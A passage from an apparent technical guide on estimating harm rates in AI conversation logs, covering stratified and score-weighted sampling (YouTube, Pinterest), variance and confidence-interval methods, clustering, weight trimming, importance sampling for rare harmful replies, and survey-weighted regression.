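| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
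| All | 100% | 0.20% | 4,000 | 24.4 |

A uniform sample would find about 8 violations and have a standard error of 0.071 percentage points, compared with 0.054 for this design. The improvement is smaller than in the million-conversation week because the high-risk stratum contains only a quarter of the violations, whereas the flagged group in that week contained 80% of the harmful conversations.

Finer strata would add little precision. When Barnett split each of the four scored strata in two, the standard error fell only to 0.052. Liu cites textbook advice to use no more than six or seven strata, and adds that fewer videos change stratum when the company retrains its classifier if the strata are broad.

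For the first quarter of 2021, YouTube reported a rate of 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. The invented day implies about the same margin, since averaging 91 independent daily estimates, each with a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, gives a standard error of 0.0057 and a 95% margin of 0.011. Barnett called the method "statistically sound", but he relied on interviews and documents, had no access to the underlying data or code, and did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

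### Pinterest's sampling weights

Pinterest uses the score directly instead of dividing it into bands. Its aim is similar to YouTube's: to estimate the share of impressions (views of an item) that go to content that breaks a given policy. In the system that Dobi and colleagues describe, each item's chance of selection depends on a sampling weight

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε).

A higher w makes an item more likely to be selected, so it works in the opposite direction from a design weight.

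C is the number of impressions the item received that day. If ν = 1 and γ = 0, an item with 1,000 impressions is 1,000 times as likely to be picked on each draw as an item with one. This is called *sampling with probability proportional to size*. It is equivalent to picking impressions at random, so the unweighted share of violating items in the sample estimates the share of violating impressions. A ν below 1 favours popular items less strongly.

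The risk score is s, and γ controls how strongly it affects selection. If two items have equal impressions and scores of 0.9 and 0.01, the higher-scoring item is 90 times as likely to be picked when γ = 1 and about 8,000 times as likely when γ = 2.

The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, even when its score is close to zero. But ε protects low-scoring items much less than selecting a share of the sample uniformly at random does. In Pinterest's simulations, ε was one millionth, so at γ = 4 the item with a score of 0.9 would be about 650,000 times as likely to be picked as the other. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median.

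Pinterest draws the sample with *weighted reservoir sampling*, which reads the log once and keeps only m items in memory, where m is the sample size. For each item, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates a key, −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the m items with the smallest keys. Items with higher weights tend to get smaller keys, so they are more likely to be sampled.

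The program also stores the threshold τ, which is the largest key that made it into the sample. An item's inclusion probability is then approximately

π ≈ 1 − exp(−wτ).

If wτ is 0.02, for example, π is about 2% and the design weight is about 50. If wτ is 3, π is 95% and the design weight is 1.05. An analyst who has τ and the items' sampling weights can recalculate the design weights.

### How much Pinterest gained

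Pinterest's production system uses ν = 1 and γ = 1. Over a year of daily runs, using the score increased the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times in three policy areas, compared with sampling by impressions alone. These figures do not measure how much more precise the rates became. In the million-conversation week, the even split yields three times as many harmful conversations as Neyman allocation but a less precise rate.

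Dobi and colleagues measured precision directly in simulations. They generated 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violating, and drew repeated samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence intervals 46% narrower. At γ = 2, the intervals were about 15% narrower than at γ = 1. At γ = 4, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large design weights dominated each estimate.

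If the score were a true probability, the square-root rule would set γ to 0.5. Higher values did better in the simulation because the simulated scores greatly overstated the risk. Under the distributions that Dobi and colleagues used, an item with a score of 0.5 had only about a 0.5% chance of being a violation. The best γ therefore depends on the classifier, so a team cannot assume Pinterest's setting will suit its own.

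The choice of estimator also contributed to the bad result at γ = 4. The simulation used a ratio estimator, which divides by an estimate of total impressions. A harmless item with a score near zero can have such a large design weight that it distorts this estimate. Dividing by the known total would avoid this problem, and in the simulation it would have made the intervals at γ = 4 roughly half as wide as those at γ = 1. But that improvement depends on the simulated classifier, which gave fewer than one in 5,000 violating items a score below 0.2. A real classifier may give low scores to a whole type of harm, and a single such item in the sample would then have a very large weight and inflate the estimate, as Jumbo does in Basu's circus example.

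Dobi and colleagues recommend running γ = 0 and γ = 1 side by side for a few days, then using the smallest γ that yields enough violations. They also monitor the effective sample size, a measure of how much precision is lost to uneven weights.

Classifiers become less accurate as content changes, so the team also tested less informative scores. Moderate deterioration made the intervals 27% wider, and severe deterioration made them 63% wider. The average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate in every case. Even with the severely degraded score, the intervals were about 12% narrower than with no score. When Pinterest updates its classifier, it calculates the rate with both the old and the new scores to check that the results agree. So far the differences have mainly been modest changes in the width of the intervals.

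*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) explains how Pinterest also uses the labels from the same daily sample to estimate the violation rate at each level of the risk score, and then uses those rates to compare groups of users in product experiments. Most scores are very low, so an ordinary sample of 10,000 items would have fewer than 200 in each of the higher score ranges. Sampling by score provides more labels in those ranges.

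### What carries over to AI conversations

Most of this design would work for conversation logs. A developer could divide conversations into a few strata by risk score, with a separate stratum for those that no classifier has scored, and use recent labels to update how the sample is allocated among the strata. It could also store the threshold and weights from each draw.

The main difference is that many people watch the same video, whereas usually only one person sees a given conversation. One label on a popular video can therefore cover millions of views, while a label on a conversation covers only that conversation. The impression count C has no direct equivalent for conversations, so a developer estimating a conversation rate can set it to 1. For a turn rate, C could be the number of assistant turns, but reviewers would have to read the whole conversation and count the harmful turns,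 because one label cannot apply to every turn in the way that Pinterest's label applies to every impression.

AI developers also measure many harms at once, and each has its own best allocation. A conversation with a high score for self-harm may have a low one for violence. One solution is to draw a separate sample for each category and have the judge check every selected conversation for all of them. If the draws are independent, with inclusion probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the chance that a conversation is in the combined sample is

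π = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

The developer needs every category's probability for each selected conversation, including the categories that did not select it.

People also adapt to classifiers. Liu warns that uploaders may switch to violations that are harder to detect, which would move harm into the low-score strata. Users who disguise harmful requests to an AI model could have the same effect. This is another reason to draw part of the sample uniformly.

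### Published rates for AI models

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a weighted harm rate for its production traffic from a design like YouTube's or Pinterest's. OpenAI comes closest, because Williams and colleagues proposed such a design for future work, but their rates come from uniform samples. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses OpenAI's production rates for 19 kinds of failure, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model, but does not describe any weighting.

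In Sharma and colleagues' study at Anthropic, a screening model selected 110,233 of 1.5 million conversations (7.35%) as potentially relevant. The selected and unselected conversations could serve as two strata. Also rating a random sample of the 1.39 million unselected conversations, and weighting the results, would give a rate that includes cases the screening model missed.

*Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests the safety of models that use software tools, includes a small weighted estimate. A person checked 83 Portuguese cases from four strata based on a judge's labels. Weighting these cases by each stratum's share of 16,822 responses gave a harmful share of 82.5%, compared with 94.8% from the judge's labels alone. The 95% interval ran from 69% to 93% because there were so few human labels. The estimate covers responses to test prompts, so it doesn't measure the harm rate in real traffic.

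Weighted sampling could save OpenAI a lot of labelling. Its uniform sample for GPT-5.4 had about 700,000 items, enough to expect about 26 cases of disallowed self-harm content. If a classifier flagged 0.1% of turns and caught 80% of these cases, Neyman allocation would give the same precision with about 158,000 labels. But a uniform sample can serve all 20 of the study's categories, and it can reveal problems that no classifier was built to detect. Williams and colleagues designed their audit to detect any new type of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 turns. A sample based on risk scores would reveal such a problem only if it scored highly or turned up in the uniform part of the sample.

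## How precise a weighted harm rate is

With 2,000 labels from each group, the weighted harm rate in the million-conversation week has a standard error of 0.050 percentage points. The developer has to estimate this standard error from the same sample, and the estimate depends heavily on how many harmful unflagged conversations the sample contains. In the 37% of samples that contain none, the usual formula gives about 0.009 points, less than a fifth of the true value.

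### The variance formula

With a correction for labelling a large part of a stratum, the variance formula behind Neyman allocation becomes

sum over strata of Wₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ²/nₕ.

Here Wₕ is the stratum's share of the log, nₕ of its Nₕ conversations have labels, and the variance of its outcomes, Sₕ², is nearly pₕ(1 − pₕ). The formula follows from the general variance formula for pairs of conversations. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* gives the joint inclusion probability of two conversations in the same stratum as nₕ(nₕ − 1)/(Nₕ(Nₕ − 1)), and selections in different strata are independent. The factor 1 − nₕ/Nₕ is zero when a stratum is fully labelled, because it then has no sampling error.

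In the even split, this factor only changes the standard error from 0.0503 to 0.0501 points, so the calculations below leave it out. The two groups contribute

flagged: 0.01² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 2,000 = 0.000000008

unflagged: 0.99² × 0.0005 × 0.9995 / 2,000 = 0.000000245.

The sum is 0.000000253, and its square root is 0.000503, or 0.0503 percentage points.

To estimate the variance from a sample, the analyst replaces each pₕ with the share of harmful cases among the stratum's labels and divides by nₕ − 1 instead of nₕ. *Modelling Complex Survey Data Using R, SAS, SPSS and Stata* (2020) points out that this estimator is exactly unbiased for stratified random sampling when the factor 1 − nₕ/Nₕ is included. This means it is right on average across samples, but the estimate from a single sample is far too low when that sample has no harmful unflagged conversation and about twice as high as it should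 be when it has two.

The Hájek estimator takes one more step because it divides one random quantity by another. Its error is

r̂ − r = (sum of (yᵢ − r)/πᵢ over the sample) / N̂,

where r̂ is the estimated rate, r the true one and N̂ the sum of the design weights. In a large sample N̂ is close to N, so N can take its place in the denominator. What remains is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate for a new outcome, (yᵢ − r)/N, and the usual variance formulas apply to it. This method is called *linearisation*. *Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* (2023) uses it because the Hájek estimator's exact variance has no closed formula. If the code selects each conversation independently, the result is

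Var(r̂) ≈ (1/N²) × Σ (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ × (yᵢ − r)²,

summed over the whole log. In the million-conversation week, harmful flagged conversations contribute 7,960 to the sum, harmful unflagged ones 243,311 and harmless ones 3,043. The square root of the total is 504, and dividing by a million gives a standard error of 0.0504 points. If the sampler instead draws exactly 2,000 conversations from each group, the linearised formula gives 0.0503 again, because subtracting r from every outcome does not change how much the outcomes vary within a group.

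### The design effect and Kish's formula

The *design effect* is an estimate's variance under the sampling design used, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, which is the number of labels a simple random sample would need to give an equally precise estimate. A simple random sample of 4,000 conversations would have a variance of 0.002495 × 0.997505 / 4,000 = 0.000000622. The even split's design effect is therefore 0.000000253 / 0.000000622, or 0.41, and its 4,000 labels give the same precision as about 9,800 randomly chosen ones.

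Analysts often use a shortcut by the statistician Leslie Kish that needs only the weights:

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / mean of the weights)².

In the example, half the weights are 5 and half are 495, so their mean is 250 and their standard deviation is 245. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1 + (245/250)² = 1.96, for an effective sample size of 2,040. That is about half the number of labels the team collected, but the design actually made each label as informative as more than two labels from a simple random sample.

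The formula is wrong here because it is valid only if outcomes vary equally in every stratum, so that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In that case, any departure from equal weights adds noise. But outcomes in the flagged group have a variance of 0.16, about 320 times the variance in the unflagged group, where the large weights mostly multiply outcomes of zero.

Zipf and Valliant (2026), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, call Kish's assumptions "extremely restrictive" and give an example with real data. To estimate total spending, they drew 50 mental health organisations with probability proportional to the number of beds. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.26, which would make the sample equivalent to 8 randomly chosen organisations. Bruce Spencer's formula, which accounts for organisations with more beds spending more, gave 0.71, which would make it equivalent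 to 70.

Kish's formula gives the correct design effect for outcomes unrelated to the risk score. If reviewers also recorded factual errors, and these were equally common in flagged and unflagged conversations, the design effect for the error rate would be exactly 1.96. Kish's effective sample size therefore shows how much precision a team loses on harms unrelated to the score. A team that maximised effective sample size would sample uniformly and get a less precise rate for the harm its classifier detects.

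### When one case moves the estimate by a fifth

Each harmful unflagged conversation in the sample adds 495 to the estimated total and 0.0495 percentage points to the estimated rate. That increase is about a fifth of the true rate. If the sample has 400 harmful flagged conversations, the estimate is 0.20% with no harmful unflagged conversations, 0.25% with one and 0.30% with two. It can fall between these values only if the flagged count changes.

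Some unflagged conversations could be harmful even if a random sample of 2,000 contains no harmful cases. If a share q of them were harmful, the probability of finding none would be (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 0.15%. A harm rate of 0.15% in that group would add 0.148 percentage points to the overall rate, more than half of the true 0.2495%. To lower the 0.15% limit to 0.02%, the team would need about 15,000 random labels, all harmless.

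A 95% confidence interval should contain the true rate in 95% of samples. The table compares four ways of calculating the interval for samples with 400 harmful flagged conversations.

| Interval | No harmful unflagged case | One harmful unflagged case | Samples whose interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.18–0.22% | 0.15–0.35% | about 63% |
| Bootstrap | 0.18–0.22% | 0.19–0.36% | about 63% |
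| Korn-Graubard | 0.09–0.39% | 0.12–0.46% | over 99% |
| Gamma | 0.18–0.36% | 0.16–0.45% | over 99% |

The normal interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. It fails whenever the sample has no harmful unflagged conversation, because the formula then treats the unflagged group as certainly harmless. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* warns that such intervals can have "terrible coverage" even in large samples. For rarer harms, they can also include impossible values, as *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data* (Kott, Andersson and Nerman, 2001) points out. If the only harmful case among the 4,000 labels were an unflagged one, the normal interval would run from −0.05% to 0.15%.

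The *bootstrap* simulates repeated sampling instead of assuming a normal curve. The analyst draws 2,000 labels with replacement from the flagged sample and 2,000 from the unflagged one, recalculates the weighted rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. But if the unflagged sample contains no harmful conversations, its resamples won't contain any either. The bootstrap then gives the same interval as the normal formula, and more repetitions do not help.

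The Korn-Graubard interval adapts the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is the exact interval for a simple random sample. *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistics package SAS, sets out the steps. First the analyst divides the number of labels by the estimated design effect to get the effective sample size, n*. An adjustment reduces n* when the sample contains few clusters, but it makes almost no difference here. If n* is larger than the actual number of labels, the analyst uses the actual number instead. The analyst then calculates the exact interval as if n* random labels had included n* × r̂ harmful ones, even if n* × r̂ is not a whole number.

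With one harmful unflagged conversation, n* is about 9,800, which the third step cuts to 4,000. The exact interval for 9.98 harmful cases in 4,000 is 0.12% to 0.46%. With no harmful unflagged conversation, the estimated variance is so small that n* is about 250,000. Without the cut, the interval would again be 0.18% to 0.22%. Most of the protection in this example therefore comes from assuming that the design did no better than simple random sampling. This assumption makes the interval wider in samples where the design really did better.

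This protection can fail when a few labels represent most of the log. Suppose the team labels 2,000 flagged conversations and only ten unflagged ones, and finds 400 harmful conversations, all of them flagged. The Korn-Graubard interval is 0.05% to 0.51%, because the method treats all 2,010 labels as evidence about the whole log. But finding no harm in ten unflagged conversations is compatible with a harm rate of 26% among all unflagged conversations, which make up 99% of the traffic.

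Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, found the same weakness in simulations of disease surveys. When 0.5% of people had the disease, the cases were concentrated among those with the highest weights, and the standard deviation of the weights was more than four times their mean, the Korn-Graubard interval could contain the true rate in fewer than 60% of samples. (The ratio is 0.98 in the even split and about 14 in the design with ten unflagged labels.)

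They recommend the gamma interval instead, which treats the weighted total as a sum of Poisson counts. To calculate the upper limit, this method adds one imaginary case with the largest weight in the sample, as if one more unflagged conversation had turned out to be harmful. The interval reached at least 95% coverage in all their simulations, but when the weights were very uneven it was often two or three times as wide as the alternatives. For 1,281 Hispanic participants in a coronavirus antibody survey, the upper limit was 20.0% with the gamma version and 11.8% with the Korn-Graubard version.

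The gamma interval seems the better default for a harm rate, because the harms that a classifier misses have the highest weights. Both methods assume the labels are correct, so errors by reviewers or judges add further uncertainty.

Official standards for publishing estimates are less useful for rare harms. Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, describes how the US National Center for Health Statistics uses Korn-Graubard intervals to decide which proportions are reliable enough to publish. The centre suppresses an estimate if its interval is at least 30 percentage points wide, or if the interval is more than 5 points wide and wider than 130% of the estimate. An interval of 0.12% to 0.46% passes because it is only 0.34 points wide, even though its upper limit is nearly four times its lower one. A team that measures rare harms therefore needs a rule based on relative width.

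### Why a Wilson interval on raw counts is wrong

Many analysts use the Wilson interval for small proportions because it stays between 0% and 100% and works well for simple random samples. It contains every rate P for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of P. But it cannot account for unequal weights or clustering, as *Geostatistical analysis and mapping of malaria risk in children of Mozambique* notes.

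The Wilson interval for the raw counts, 401 harmful cases in 4,000 labels, runs from 9.1% to 11.0%. This is far above the true rate of 0.25% because the raw share is biased. Using the weighted counts, 2,495 harmful conversations in 1,000,000, gives an interval of 0.240% to 0.259%, which is too narrow because it is calculated as if reviewers had read all 1,000,000 conversations.

*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* (2017) gives the correct extension. The interval consists of the values of P for which

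(r̂ − P)² ≤ 1.96² × P(1 − P)/n*,

with the weighted rate r̂ and the effective sample size n* in place of the raw share and the number of labels. It has the same problem as Korn-Graubard when the sample contains no harmful unflagged case, so n* needs the same upper limit.

### Clustering by user

If a team draws users first and then labels several turns from each, the loss of precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two turns from the same user. With n̄ turns per user and equal weights, the design effect is approximately

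1 + ρ(n̄ − 1).

Suppose a team labels 20 turns from each of 500 users, 1% of turns are harmful and ρ is 0.05. If one of a user's turns is harmful, another turn from that user has about a 6% chance of being harmful. The design effect is 1.95, so the 10,000 labels give about as much precision as 5,100 independent ones. Labelling 200 turns per user would raise the total to 100,000 labels but the effective sample size only to about 9,100. Sampling more users therefore improves precision much more than labelling more turns from each user.

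In real surveys, clustering and uneven weights together can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Ward gives the example of a survey of 45,710 visits to American doctors, grouped into 2,179 clusters. The effective sample size for estimating the share of visits by patients with congestive heart failure was 8,959.

An ordinary bootstrap that resamples turns would miss this loss because it treats turns as independent. In the example with 500 users, its standard error would be about 28% too low. The analyst should instead resample users. For each resample, the analyst draws 500 users with replacement, keeps all of each user's labelled turns and their weights together, and recalculates the rate. If the original design had strata of light and heavy users, the analyst resamples within each stratum. The variation between resamples then reflects the chance involved in which users were sampled.

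Linearisation can estimate the variance without resampling. The analyst adds up the weighted residuals, (yᵢ − r̂)/πᵢ, for each user and calculates how much these user totals vary within each stratum. *Sampling distributions for complex design variance estimators in a Fay-Herriot model* (2026) uses this approach for stratified cluster samples and notes that the estimated variance is zero if a subgroup contains only one sampled cluster. A harm rate for Welsh conversations that all came from one user would therefore appear to have no sampling error.

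Whether clustering matters also depends on how the team drew the sample and what it wants to know. If it drew turns directly and at random from the log, the sampling variance of that log's rate of harmful turns is still p(1 − p)/n, even if a few users account for much of the harm. But if the team uses last week's rate to forecast next week's, chance also affects which users are active. One persistent user who leaves could remove a large part of the measured harm, so resampling users gives a more realistic margin of error for the forecast.

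### Trimming large weights

When a few large weights dominate an estimate, analysts sometimes *trim* them by setting an upper limit. Suppose the developer in the million-conversation week replaces every weight above 100 with 100. The 400 harmful flagged conversations still have a weight of 5 each, but the harmful unflagged one counts for 100 conversations instead of 495. The estimated total falls from 2,495 harmful conversations to 2,100.

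The effect on the rate depends on the denominator. Dividing by the known size of the log gives 2,100/1,000,000 = 0.21%. Dividing by the sum of the trimmed weights gives

2,100 / (2,000 × 5 + 2,000 × 100) = 2,100/210,000 = 1.0%,

four times the true rate. Trimming has reduced the unflagged group from 990,000 conversations to 200,000, so the flagged group makes up 4.8% of the weighted sample instead of 1%. Survey software that computes a weighted average uses the second denominator, so a developer who trims the weights column and reruns the same code would get 1.0%.

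For a single week, the trimmed estimate with the correct denominator would be slightly more accurate than the untrimmed one. It has a standard error of 0.013 points and a bias of 0.04 points, which together give a root-mean-square error of 0.042 points, compared with 0.050 for the untrimmed estimate.

But trimming always biases the estimate downwards, so averaging weekly estimates does not remove the bias. Trimming also hides changes in the amount of harm that the classifier misses. If that harm doubled, the true rate would rise from 0.25% to 0.30%, but the trimmed estimate would rise only from 0.21% to 0.22% on average. Drawing part of the sample uniformly is safer because it prevents extreme weights. A team that trims anyway should publish the untrimmed rate beside the trimmed one.

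### Harms too rare for any log sample

Some failures are so rare that the sample would contain no cases even with a good classifier and a large budget. The log also contains only one reply to each prompt, although the model might have answered differently. A prompt that got a harmless reply may have had a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful one. At that rate, millions of similar prompts would produce hundreds of harmful replies.

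In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave small open-weight models the same 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random replies per request, 74.0% had produced at least one harmful answer.

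Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, and it is still imprecise for rare failures. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 leave a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues therefore used *importance sampling*, which draws replies from a different model that produces harmful ones more often. They made this unsafe model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations, which pushes it towards harmful answers. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives reply x and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe one does, the estimated chance of harm for a prompt is

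(1/k) × sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over k replies from the unsafe model,

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 tries, the unsafe model does so one time in five, and every harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe model. Out of 500 replies from the unsafe model, about 100 would be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a case, so the estimate for the original model is about (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would most likely contain no harmful ones.

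The *likelihood ratio* p(x)/q(x) acts as a design weight. It reduces the influence of replies that the procedure made more likely and increases the influence of those it made less likely. The resulting estimator is most similar to the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, since each reply is an independent draw and can occur twice. The unsafe model must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can, just as every conversation needs a positive inclusion probability.

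Very large ratios cause the same problem as very large design weights. If the original model's typical harmful reply is rare for the unsafe model, most samples will miss it and a few will greatly overestimate its probability. To limit this, Angell and colleagues mixed some of the original model's probabilities into the unsafe model's and used only the original model after the first part of a reply. The two probabilities are identical from that point, so the rest of the text does not affect the ratio.

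The method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually does not. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, and a judge labelled the results.

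Another 2026 method, logit path extrapolation, blends the original model with a less safe version in different proportions. It measures how often the blends comply with a harmful request, then extends the trend to the original model. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, it needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling to distinguish requests that the model sometimes obeyed from those it never obeyed in 100,000 tries. It also did better than importance sampling at this task. However, it relies on an observed straight-line trend in the logarithm of the compliance rate, so its estimates aren't guaranteed to be right on average.

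Importance sampling can be combined with a weighted sample of prompts from the log. The two weights multiply:

weight of a reply = (1/πᵢ) × p(x)/q(x).

If an unflagged prompt has a design weight of 495 and a harmful reply to it has a likelihood ratio of 1/2,000, the reply's combined weight is about 0.25. Adding up these weights for all the harmful replies, then dividing by k and by the number of prompts in the log, gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate the model would have on average if it answered all the prompts again. That rate differs slightly from the rate in the log, which records only the replies users happened to get. The estimate assumes that the model has the same tools and context as in production.

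How much the combination helps depends on how evenly the risk is spread across prompts. If every unflagged prompt in the million-conversation week had the same 0.05% chance of a harmful reply, importance sampling could remove nearly all the uncertainty about that group. If 495 prompts always led to harm and the rest never did, it would remove none, because the team would still have to draw one of the 495 to see any harm. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The risk in real traffic is therefore probably very uneven, and a team that can collect more replies should use most of them on additional prompts.

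## Pseudo-likelihood weighting for fitted models

A developer may want to know more than its model's overall harm rate, such as whether the model does worse on medical questions than on others, or in Welsh than in English. If the rate fell after an update, the developer may want to know whether the new version is safer or users asked fewer risky questions. A separate weighted rate for each group of outputs can answer the simplest of these questions. But 20 topics, 50 languages and two model versions make 2,000 groups, so 4,000 labels would average only two per group.

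*Logistic regression* copes with this by assuming that each feature of a conversation multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor, whatever its other features are:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the conversation is harmful, the x's are its features, and the β's are coefficients to estimate. Suppose x₁ is 1 for medical conversations and 0 for others. If the slope β₁ is 0.8, the odds of harm are e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as high for a medical conversation as for a non-medical one with the same other features. The intercept β₀ sets the overall level of the odds.

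### Weighting the likelihood

If the developer had labels for the whole log, it would choose the coefficients that make those labels most probable. In practice it would maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log f(yᵢ) over all N conversations, where f is p for a harmful conversation and 1 − p for a harmless one. This sum is a total over the log, just like the number of harmful conversations, so Horvitz-Thompson weighting can estimate it from a sample:

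pseudo-log-likelihood = sum of wᵢ × log f(yᵢ) over the sampled units,

where wᵢ is the design weight 1/πᵢ. *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019) traces the method to papers by Binder in 1983 and Skinner in 1989. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) explains that this is not a genuine likelihood, because it leaves out the dependence between sampled units and the variability of the weights. It gives good coefficients, but their standard errors need separate treatment.

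(Julian Besag's pseudo-likelihood, from the 1970s, is a different method. It is for spatial data such as the pixels of an image, and it multiplies together the probability of each pixel's value given its neighbours' values. It has nothing to do with sampling weights.)

With no features in the model, the pseudo-log-likelihood is the sum of wᵢ × [yᵢ log p + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p)]. Setting its slope to zero gives

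sum of wᵢ(yᵢ − p) = 0, so p = (sum of wᵢyᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ).

This is the Hájek rate. In the million-conversation week it is again 0.2495% if the sample has the expected counts. With features, there is one such equation for the intercept and one for each feature:

sum of wᵢxᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

For a yes-or-no feature such as "medical", the weighted number of harmful medical conversations must equal the weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of harm across all medical conversations in the sample. Lumley and Scott (2017), in *Fitting Regression Models to Survey Data*, note that all the major survey packages solve these *weighted score equations*. The solution estimates the coefficients that the developer would get by fitting the same model to the whole log, even if the model is wrong.

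Suppose a tenth of the conversations in the million-conversation week are medical. The classifier flags 1% of conversations in each topic, but it catches only 40% of the harm in medical conversations, compared with 90% in other topics.

| | Medical | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the log | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 200 | 1,800 |
| Harmful and unflagged | 295 | 200 |
| True harm rate | 0.495% | 0.222% |
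| Conversations labelled | 400 | 3,600 |
| Harmful cases expected among the labels | 40.6 | 360.4 |
| Raw share of harmful cases | 10.1% | 10.0% |

The true odds of harm are 2.2 times as high for medical conversations. An unweighted regression on the 4,000 labels would give an odds ratio of about 1.0, so the developer would conclude that topic makes no difference. A weighted regression on the expected counts gives 2.2.

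Comparing groups, however, takes many more labels than estimating one overall rate. A real sample of this size would not settle the question, because it would contain only about one harmful unflagged conversation. The weighted odds ratio would be about 1.0 if the sample contained no such conversation, about 3.5 if it contained one that was medical, and about 0.8 if it contained one that wasn't. If a judge labelled a tenth of the unflagged conversations (99,000), it would find about 50 harmful ones, and the estimate would usually fall between 1.7 and 2.9.

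### Standard errors for a weighted fit

The usual standard errors for a weighted fit come from the *sandwich variance*, which Binder derived for a wide class of models in 1983:

variance of the coefficients ≈ A⁻¹BA⁻¹.

The matrix A measures how quickly the left side of the weighted score equations moves away from zero as the coefficients change. For logistic regression, it is the weighted sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ. B is the variance of the left side of the score equations. Because the left side is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of a total, the analyst can calculate B from the strata and user clusters, as for a harm rate.

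With no features in the model, A is 1,000,000 × 0.002495 × 0.997505, or 2,489. The weighted total has a standard deviation of 503 conversations, so the log odds of harm have a standard error of 503/2,489 = 0.202. Converted back to a rate, the standard error is 0.050 percentage points, the same as linearisation gave for the Hájek estimator.

Regression software that isn't designed for surveys typically reports A⁻¹ alone. Like a Wilson interval on weighted counts, this wrongly treats one conversation with a weight of 495 as 495 labelled conversations. The standard error would be 0.020, a tenth of the correct value. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026) gives an example from a childcare survey, in which unscaled weights would make 6,809 observations count as about 119,593.

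Rescaling the weights to sum to the number of labels leaves the coefficients unchanged and removes the worst of the error. But in the example the standard error becomes 0.317, which is more than 50% too large, because the software treats the data as a simple random sample of 4,000. Lumley and Scott say that rescaled weights typically give standard errors of the right order of magnitude, which mattered more before survey software was widely available.

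### Sampling by outcome

Sometimes a developer has the labels but not the features. Suppose a judge has labelled all one million conversations, and the developer wants to know whether harm is more common when users present their requests as fiction. The log doesn't record which requests were presented as fiction, so people have to read the conversations. The team reads all 2,495 harmful conversations and a random 1% of the harmless ones, about 9,975. Epidemiologists call this a *case-control* design, and economists call it *choice-based sampling*.

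The harm rate in this sample is 2,495/12,470, or 20.0%. Yet an unweighted logistic regression still gives the right slopes. As before, the odds of harm in the sample are the odds in the log multiplied by π₁/π₀, the ratio of the inclusion probabilities of harmful and harmless conversations. Because selection depends only on the label, this ratio is the same whatever a conversation's features. Taking logarithms,

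log odds in the sample = [β₀ + log(π₁/π₀)] + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The sampling changes only the intercept. Here π₁/π₀ is 1/0.01 = 100, so the intercept is too high by log 100, or 4.605. With no features in the model, the fitted intercept is log(2,495/9,975) = −1.386. Subtracting 4.605 gives −5.991, which converts to a harm rate of 0.2495%.

Adding the fiction feature shows what happens to a slope:

| | Fiction | Not fiction |
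|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the log | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Harmful conversations, all read | 1,497 | 998 |
| Harmless conversations read | 985 | 8,990 |
| Harm rate in the log | 1.50% | 0.11% |
| Harm rate in the sample | 60.3% | 10.0% |

The odds ratio is 13.7 in both the log and the sample. The ratio of the harm rates is 13.5 in the log but 6.0 in the sample, so a team that compared raw sample rates would understate this ratio by more than half.

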